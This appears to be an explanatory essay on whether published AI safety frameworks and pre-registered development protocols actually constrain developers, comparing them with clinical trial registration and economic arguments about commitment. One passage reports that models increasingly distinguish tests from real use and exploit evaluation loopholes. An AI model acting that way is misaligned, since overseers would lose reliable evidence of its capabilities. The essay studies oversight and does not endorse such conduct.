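# Would pre-registered AI development protocols constrain what developers later do?

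## What registering an AI development protocol means

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before starting work, so that other people can later compare the work with the plan. Medical researchers have pre-registered clinical trials on a large scale since 2005. Borrowing heavily from medicine, some researchers and policy writers now want the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish similar plans, stating which tests they will run on a new model, which results would trigger action, and what action they would then take. A development protocol is a plan of this kind, covering how a developer will test, safeguard, pause and release its models.

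### One trial, from registration to publication

In February 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began a trial of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, in adults hospitalised with Covid-19. Half the patients received the drug and half a placebo. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, was first posted on 21 February 2020, the day enrolment began (*Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT)*, 2020).

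The most important line in such an entry is the primary outcome, the measurement by which the researchers will judge whether the treatment worked. Naming it in advance prevents them from choosing whichever outcome looks best after the trial. The remdesivir entry lists more than thirty outcomes, from blood counts to days on a ventilator, and with that many, at least one will usually look good by luck. If a drug does nothing and researchers test twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

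The primary outcome named in this trial's registry entry changed twice. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, a systematic review, describes the changes. In February the primary outcome was the patient's condition on day 15, rated on a seven-point severity scale. On 20 March the team moved to an eight-point scale. Two days later the trial's statisticians proposed replacing the day-15 measure as the primary outcome with time to recovery, the number of days until a patient no longer needed hospital care.

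In a paper published on 22 May, Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues (2020) dated the second change and said it was made because evidence from outside the trial suggested that Covid-19 ran a longer course than doctors had thought. When the statisticians proposed the change, 72 patients had enrolled, no interim results existed, and the statisticians did not know who was receiving the drug. The paper reports results on both the new measure and the old one. Median recovery time was 11 days with remdesivir and 15 with placebo, and on the old day-15 measure the odds of a better score were 1.5 times as high with the drug.

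*Are there reasons to doubt remdesivir* (2020), an opinion piece published on KevinMD before the trial paper, used the registry to show that time to recovery had started out as secondary outcomes 28, 29 and 30, and that the team redefined it when they made it the primary outcome. The critic thought the team was making it easier for a failing drug to succeed. The trial paper largely answers that charge, because the people who proposed the change could not see whether the drug was failing. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, a later statistical paper, uses the trial as its motivating example of a change prompted by new outside knowledge. Still, this argument could not have happened without the dated registry entry. The registry's history also shows that the original outcome used a seven-point scale, which the paper's methods section leaves out. Beigel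 and colleagues describe that outcome in terms of the eight-point scale.

In this case the team made an amendment, which is a change to the registered plan itself. If the team had left the plan unchanged and explained in the paper how it departed from it, that would have been a declared deviation. A silent deviation is a departure that the paper doesn't disclose. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those registered, by dropping, adding or re-ranking them, and it is common enough to have its own research literature.

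### Where trial registration came from

The original worry was broader than switched outcomes. Drug companies and academics tended to publish the trials that came out well and leave the others unpublished, a practice called selective reporting. A doctor who read every published trial of a drug could still get a badly skewed picture.

Congress passed the first US registration law in 1997, for trials of experimental drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, according to the registry's official timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*. Researchers registered few trials there until journals began to require it. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members would consider a trial for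 publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005. Researchers' careers depend on publishing in those journals, and *Update on the clinical trial landscape* dates the first rise in registrations to 2005. By May 2022 the registry held over 400,000 studies.

The editors soon found that a completed registration form can be useless. In *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), they complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name. They also adopted a World Health Organization list of 20 required items, including the registration date and a primary outcome with the time of measurement.

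A second US law, in force from 27 September 2007, widened the range of trials that sponsors had to register, required them to post summary results for certain trials, and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. In *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov*, Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2016) described compliance with the results requirement as low and partly blamed ambiguous wording in the statute. The regulation they were introducing took effect on 18 January 2017, with compliance due from 18 April (*FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*). It requires registrants to give the name, metric and time point of each outcome measure, such as "change in blood pressure from baseline at three months" rather than just "blood pressure". When sponsors submit results, they must also provide the full protocol and analysis plan, including amendments that an ethics board approved. Zarin and colleagues explained that readers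 need this level of detail to tell whether anything has changed since registration.

### The same entry for an AI model

An AI development protocol would need the same parts, plus one that trials mostly lack.

| Part of the entry | Remdesivir trial | AI development protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Patient's condition on a severity scale | Score on a named test of a dangerous capability |
| Timing | Day 15 | Set points in training, before internal use, before release |
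| Result that matters | Difference between drug and placebo | A threshold: a level of capability that triggers action |
| Promised action | Report of the result, good or bad | Stronger safeguards, a delay, a pause |
| Who decides | Trial team, with advice from an independent monitoring board | A named executive, a board or an outside body |
| Record of changes | Dated versions in a public registry | Dated versions, with reasons and the old text |

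A registered protocol needs enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer followed each step. In a hypothetical example, the developer would ask the model 200 questions about laboratory work on viruses before release, with its safeguards switched off. If the model answered more than 60% correctly, the developer would hold it back until an outside team had spent 100 hours trying, and failing, to break the safeguards. The head of safety would make the decision and publish the score within 30 days.

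An AI development protocol needs to specify timing more carefully than a drug trial protocol does. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a group that tests advanced models, points out that many company policies concentrate on testing before public release. By then, staff may have used the model internally for months, and someone may have stolen it. A protocol that mentions only release doesn't cover that period.

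The analogy fits less well in the row for promised actions. Researchers who register a trial commit to measuring something and, in the better systems, to reporting it. They can fully honour the registration by reporting that the drug failed. But a developer who registers a threshold may have to hold back a product it has spent a great deal of money on.

### What exists now, and what others have proposed

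AI has no central public registry for entries like this. The nearest thing is the safety framework, a document in which an AI company publishes its own plan. Anthropic issued the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

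At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on advisers from some 30 countries. The frameworks usually include tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds, security measures to prevent theft of the model, and responses ranging from access restrictions to a pause in development. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Bengio and colleagues also found that companies often don't tie risk thresholds to measurable evidence of harm, so readers have to infer the thresholds from the responses the companies choose. In the report's next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that most such efforts remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices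 into law.

A safety framework is a standing policy for all of a company's future models, whereas a trial registry entry covers one trial. Each company chooses its own headings, hosts the document on its own website and archives its own old versions, so no outside body records when each version was published. Checking whether a company followed its framework also depends mostly on the company's own account of what it did. The version of Anthropic's framework assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) committed the company to publishing summaries of its capability and safeguard reports whenever it deployed a model, and to notifying the US government in some cases. It did not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

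Most proposals for AI registries would register models rather than development protocols. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called for registration of large generative models, mainly to separate scrupulous developers from people who avoid even minimal disclosure. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a detailed version in *AI Model Registries*. Developers would report a model's size, training data, computing power, security and test results to a national government before deployment, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Governments would fine developers who failed to register, and business users would have to check that a model was registered. The paper's summary of the registry's contents does not include thresholds or what the developer will do on reaching one. The registry would also be confidential to some degree, which limits what the public could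 compare.

Other proposals come closer to a registered plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies notify the government before a large training run and, eventually, submit a risk assessment with their testing plans. Hill, in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, briefly sketches an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" in which a company could deploy a high-risk system only after the system met predefined safety and trust thresholds. His main concern is psychological and social harm. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists pre-registration of research plans, which inspectors would read, among 28 ways to verify an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

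Researchers have also applied pre-registration to AI research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a pre-registration and reporting protocol for AI evaluations. Jessica Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, describes a two-stage form for machine-learning researchers, who complete the second half after training a model but before touching the test data. She and her co-authors watched six doctoral students use it. When asked what they would have tried if their scores had been disappointing, three described steps, such as retuning the model and rerunning the test, that could have compromised the result if not fully reported. Hullman concedes that the form remains "an honor system". These protocols aim to produce the honest test scores that a threshold depends on, but they do not commit a company to act on those scores.

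Compared with these, a true protocol registry would add an outside date stamp, common fields and a permanent copy of every earlier version. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises the concern that omitting hazardous work from a public database could leave conspicuous gaps that a novice could use as a guide. A protocol registry would have the same problem, since tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, would need some of their content sealed.

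### What "constrain" means

A protocol constrains a developer to the extent that the developer acts differently with the protocol on public record than it would have without it.

Whether a protocol constrained a developer is a different question from whether the developer followed it. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model above some threshold, and adds them when a model crosses it. If the company would have added them anyway, out of fear of lawsuits or because its own staff insisted, the protocol changed nothing. Now suppose another company promises a six-month delay and waits only two months. It broke its protocol, but if it would otherwise have released the model at once, the protocol still delayed the release by two months. A compliance review, an outside check of whether a developer followed its own protocol, would pass the first company and fail the second, even though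 the protocol changed only the second company's behavior.

Developers write their own protocols, which weakens the constraint, because the easiest promise to keep is to do what they already intend. A threshold could even make release easier by letting a model that scores just under it go out with less argument than if there were no threshold.

The remdesivir trial has the same ambiguity. The team followed good practice by reporting its original day-15 outcome alongside the new one. The public registry entry may have made them do so, or careful government scientists under worldwide scrutiny might have done it anyway. One case is not enough to tell which. Better evidence would come from comparing behaviour before and after a rule, or from seeing a developer do something burdensome that competitors who had not made the same promise did not do. The jump in registrations in 2005 is evidence of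 the first kind, but it shows only that the editors' rule got researchers to register, not that registration changed how they ran or reported their trials.

### Four ways out of a protocol

The simplest way to depart from a registered protocol is to do it silently. The developer skips a promised test, or runs a shorter one, and does not mention it. Outsiders can detect this only if the developer publishes an account of its testing detailed enough to compare with the plan, or if an insider reveals it.

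A developer can also keep the protocol's text but reinterpret it. If the protocol promises testing "before deployment", the company may decide that a preview for selected customers is not deployment. If it promises "adequate" safeguards, the company judges what is adequate. Such reinterpretation is hard to call a breach, and it relies on the same vagueness that the 2017 US rule tried to remove from trial entries.

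A developer can openly remove an obligation by amending the protocol. It rewrites the threshold or the promised action before it applies, then complies with the new version. Plans do need to change, and the remdesivir amendment was defensible because the statisticians could not see the results, the reason came from outside the trial, and the paper still reported the old outcome. A developer that raises a threshold a few weeks before a release will find it harder to offer the same assurances, because its staff will usually have a fair idea of how the new model scores. A registry with dated versions would show when the change was made but would not prevent it.

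Finally, a developer can avoid its commitments by never declaring that a model has reached the threshold. The developer commonly designs the test, decides how hard to push the model for its best performance, and interprets the score. Any of these choices can lead it to conclude, even in good faith, that the model falls short. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A threshold without a number makes it even easier to conclude that a model falls short. A protocol can reduce this problem by stating in advance what the developer will do if its tests are inconclusive.

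## The case that a published protocol binds its author

The people who designed the first safety frameworks expected publication to make promises harder to break, though not impossible. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which made the original case, predicted that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks from AI and presented such commitments as a first step that companies could take before regulation. "Responsible scaling policy" was METR's name for what most companies now call a safety framework, and Anthropic still uses the term.

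Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, and is married to the company's president, so his later evidence comes from a well-informed insider with a stake in the answer.

### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to build them. Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training, until that person had a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky called this a tripwire capability. The developer could release such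 a model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and could keep the model at all only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices try to build a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Developers mostly give models easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails them could not help a novice build a weapon. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommended requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

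He thought the format could appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. People who thought dangerous models were close would expect safeguards soon, while sceptics would expect developers to do little more than run tests.

Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results when it reviewed two and a half years of its own policy. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. But once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution but had a weak case for persuading others to act. It counted this as a failure, and was also disappointed by how slowly governments had moved. It claimed successes in its own safeguards and in its influence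 on other companies and early AI laws.

### Reputation

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published plan and publicise any gap. The company may then lose the trust of customers, recruits or regulators, and managers who foresee that loss have a reason to follow the plan. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that companies will work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have publicly linked to safety.

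Outsiders compare what companies do with what they published. METR's unofficial archive, *Published company policies*, partly makes up for the lack of a registry and lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compared companies' conduct with promises they had made in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputed the accusation.

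If reputation binds developers, they should also take expensive or inconvenient steps to avoid a visible gap between their protocol and what they do. Karnofsky gives a small example from Anthropic, which in 2025 published a report explaining how it met its own safeguard standard. He says that colleagues discussing a change to the safeguards have since often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the report's next update. Breaches that outsiders exposed without consequences for the company, or that they had no way of seeing, would be evidence against this mechanism.

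Many breaches would be hard to see. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that the few people who implement a framework know more about compliance than senior managers, the board and most employees, and far more than customers or governments. They propose outside compliance reviews. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews.

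A review cannot hold a company to a promise the company has changed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can revise the commitment whenever it likes. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast.

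Karnofsky replied that "anytime" was a poor description, because he had begun pushing for the change a year earlier and it had taken great effort. He wanted some friction in changing the rules, though less than he had met, and he wanted critics to judge each revision on its merits. He also pointed out that earlier versions had allowed the rules to be loosened if competitors did not follow similar ones.

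Anthropic did lose some trust over the change, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. In a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Karnofsky had expected people to be upset, and the company went ahead anyway, so it seems to have been willing to accept the damage to its reputation.

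### Staff who can cite the rule

Publication may also change how a company plans its work and settles internal disagreements. Managers estimate when a model will reach one of the policy's thresholds and budget to have the required safeguard ready in time. An employee who needs help from another department can cite the policy, and a designated officer or the board can step in if the department refuses.

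Anthropic's best evidence comes from a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, the company developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025.

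Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, without something very like the policy. The work involved people across the company. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live systems and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, rule on exemption applications, and make sure partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous, but the policy settled whether the company wanted this done.

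Karnofsky's account of security is less flattering. The policy prompted a large effort to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and much of it went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He worries that Anthropic neglected duller and broader security work as a result. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required protection against sophisticated insiders. He is even unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved as much attention as it got. These admissions make his central claim more credible, but it is still one insider's judgement of what would have happened without the policy.

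If he is right, spending on a safeguard should rise before a model reaches the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic has said that its security and other safety teams had to greatly expand hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Companies with a rule should also have stronger safeguards than comparable companies without one, but this is hard to check because Anthropic's main rivals have frameworks too.

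Missing a deadline or weakening a safeguard after customers complained would count against the mechanism. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was trying to ease some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after complaints about how often they refused requests. If the company removes only mistaken refusals, it has broken no promise, but its customers were still pushing against its caution.

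The most damaging objection, which Karnofsky himself raises, is that a rule with severe consequences gives staff a reason to conclude that it does not apply. Anthropic's next thresholds seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought the company could not achieve in time without something close to a pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company judged unreasonably.

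Karnofsky's answer is to set goals that are ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner in a five-kilometre race will go faster chasing a personal record than chasing the world record. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of such goals and grades its own progress. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure, but he admits that this is an open question.

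On this answer, a published protocol can still bind a developer, but not necessarily when keeping a promise would cost the developer most. Anthropic says that it introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", so the episode is good evidence that a company can use a published rule to organise work it can afford, but poor evidence that it would keep a rule that threatened its business.

### Rivals who copy the rule

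A developer can more easily stick to an expensive rule if its competitors bear the same expense. Anthropic hoped that publishing first would start a "race to the top", in which other companies adopted similar policies and legislators eventually required them of everyone.

By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later built comparable classifiers against biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve published frameworks. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

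Similar wording in companies' frameworks is weak evidence that the companies act similarly. xAI's framework, for example, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The frameworks may also have spread because signatories of the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish them. The biological-weapons classifiers are better evidence of a race to the top, because they cost money to run and the Seoul commitments did not specifically include them. It would count as evidence against a race to the top if rivals declined to follow the cautious company, or gained an advantage while it held back.

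METR anticipated that last danger in 2023 and suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue its work if it believed that other companies' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. METR hoped to spare responsible companies a pointless halt while forcing them to be candid about the danger.

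By 2026 Karnofsky doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. Williams and Freund warned that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now copy its looser promises without the new public reporting that came with them.

Karnofsky replies that little would be lost, since he does not believe any leading company would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy. He would rather companies compete on the quality of their published risk reports, which outsiders can compare. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

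Supporters of this view look to the law for companies that will not follow voluntarily. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. Anthropic credits voluntary frameworks with informing early rules such as California's SB 53. Karnofsky concedes that lawmakers have so far mostly required developers to have a framework, and have not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

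### When a public statement becomes enforceable

General US law already punishes some misleading statements, including statements about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's response to the 2023 White House pledges, argued that this power covers voluntary promises about AI. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for transferring European personal data. States have nearly identical powers.

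Shareholders can also sue a company over misleading statements. *The LLM Public Offering* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) explains that a company selling shares to the US public must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important.

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) shows how much wording can matter. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court allowed key claims to proceed. The judge rejected the claim over the phrase "fully driverless" because investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. The judge allowed the claim over "Level 4 autonomy" because a published industry standard defines the term, so the court could measure Cruise's statements against it.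 The court also compared Cruise's public account of the accident with regulators' records. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a numerical threshold gives a court a benchmark for its later claims.

If this mechanism works, regulators or investors should win cases over broken safety frameworks, and companies should change their conduct to avoid such cases. Most litigation so far concerns other kinds of statement. Fortune's April 2026 article on AI securities suits counted 51 AI-related class actions in five years, and a significant majority included claims that companies had exaggerated their AI capabilities. Florida's 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). The suit relies partly on the state's deceptive-practices law, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.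 In August 2026 the FTC was concentrating on companies that distort AI outputs for undisclosed purposes (Holland & Knight, 2026).

A lawsuit in Hawaii comes closer to enforcing a protocol. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI*, published in Scientific American, the plaintiff asks for a pause until OpenAI implements safety measures it has itself called necessary, including its published framework. The claims include public nuisance, so the case would not directly test whether breaking a framework counts as deception.

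Legal risk can also weaken protocols by encouraging vague language. According to Keystone, a consultancy, courts often dismiss securities claims over "puffery", meaning statements too vague to prove true or false. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. A developer that applied this advice to its safety framework would reduce its legal risk because fewer of its actions would count as breaking the framework.

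Kelley Drye notes that careful drafting does not always protect a company, because the FTC judges the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. But the firm admits that most of the agency's privacy cases settled, so courts have tested the theory less than the number of cases suggests. AI statutes address vagueness more firmly. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and lists topics those frameworks must cover, including thresholds, although each developer still writes its own.

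## The case that publication alone does not bind

Developers also interpret and amend the protocols they write. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". That officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule without advance notice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. The group also recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

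Sceptics expect a company with this much control to loosen a rule once following it becomes expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that, with one exception, AI companies had broken every promise he could recall them making to do something safe and expensive later. Garrison Lovely, a journalist quoted in the same post, called self-regulation a farce.

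Other critics think the same written rule could bind a company if outsiders checked compliance and violations had serious enough consequences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that without external enforcement, even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards. Similarly, Anthropic's policy concludes that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government interventions that "shift incentives, facilitate monitoring and coordination".

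### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how a well-informed government with good intentions can fail to carry out its own best plan. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once houses are standing, the government will want to protect the houses. So they build, and army engineers then put up dams and levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best promise to make now may no longer be the best one to keep when it falls due.

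Kydland and Prescott set the problem out in two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well things turn out for society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public's decisions respond to policy, and the first decision depends partly on what people expect the government to do later. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as fixed. It picks the π₂ at which

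(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could settle π₂ at the outset would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much the later policy changes the public's earlier decision, such as whether to build on the flood plain. By the second period people have already decided, so the government ignores this term. Unless the term is zero, society ends up worse off than if the government had been able to commit to its later policy in advance. Kydland and Prescott attribute this to the lack of any "mechanism to induce future policymakers" to consider how their choices affect people's earlier decisions, and they stress that it can happen even when the government is not short-sighted.

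A developer's promise to pause also influences people long before the pause is due, including researchers who worry about AI and are deciding whether to join the company, and legislators deciding whether they need a stricter law. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, alleged that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit such researchers, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but he disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had meant to make such commitments easier to write into law. He also conceded that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

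Suppose that promising to pause if a model reaches some threshold brings a company $300 million worth of recruits and goodwill, and that the pause will eventually cost $200 million. The promise is then worth making. But when a model reaches the threshold, the company already has the $300 million, and pausing would cost it $200 million. It will pause only if it expects to lose more than $200 million by breaking its promise. If recruits and legislators can foresee this, the promise will not win them over.

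The argument from time inconsistency allows for flexible rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer on Kydland and Prescott's work, points out that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as the policymaker sets them in advance. An if-then commitment is a rule of this kind, and it can cover many possible test results without letting the developer decide afterwards what each result requires.

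Thomas defends Anthropic by arguing that nobody could sensibly set precise thresholds years ahead. If so, dropping a threshold may simply mean that the company has learned something. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even when nobody learns anything new, so a developer's reason for changing a commitment may show which explanation fits. A developer has learned something if it replaces a biology test because experiments have shown that the test measures the wrong skill. But if it drops a promised pause because rivals are close behind, it is abandoning the promise in the situation where it was supposed to matter. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise wrote that commitments exist so that people can rely on them in unfavourable conditions.

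Anthropic's decision to remove its pause pledge fits both descriptions. Thomas cited the difficulty of setting thresholds, while Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

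### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to companies that carry on. Both OpenAI and Anthropic account for this problem in their frameworks.

OpenAI's clause is section 4.3 of its 2025 framework. It applies when another developer releases a model that reaches either of the framework's capability thresholds, "High" or "Critical", without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI writes that if it rigorously confirms such a release, "then we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the document, summarizes the clause as "we may adjust our requirements."

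OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. If terrorists can get the same help elsewhere, refusing them achieves little. Under the conditions it sets itself, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back up that claim.

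Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Its conditions make it stricter than a one-line summary suggests, and it requires OpenAI to announce any change, which rules out a silent deviation. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and it would do so just when a rival's release had made OpenAI's safeguards a commercial disadvantage.

If several companies adopted this clause, they could not lower one another's standards indefinitely, because each would have to stay above the rival it was responding to. But they could all drop to just above the least careful developer, so the company that had promised least would largely determine how much protection the others had to provide.

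The clause is also in a voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to define its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The company names a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's frontier AI law. California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks therefore applies most directly to that text.

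OpenAI may not keep the clause in its present form. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In the 2025 text, OpenAI says it will halt further development at this threshold until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also says it expects to update the framework before any model gets that far. Since OpenAI writes the standard, it can avoid the halt by writing the standard in time. That could be responsible planning or a way around the rule, depending on how demanding the standard is.

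Anthropic's equivalent is Appendix A of its 2026 policy, which covers models that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

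The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delaying if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when such a promise would be hardest to keep, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. The previous version of the policy said more bluntly that if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world, "Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

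Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Anthropic's policy, this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The policy also makes the argument harder to use casually by requiring both the board and the trust to approve the risk report when a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Normally, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need to approve it.

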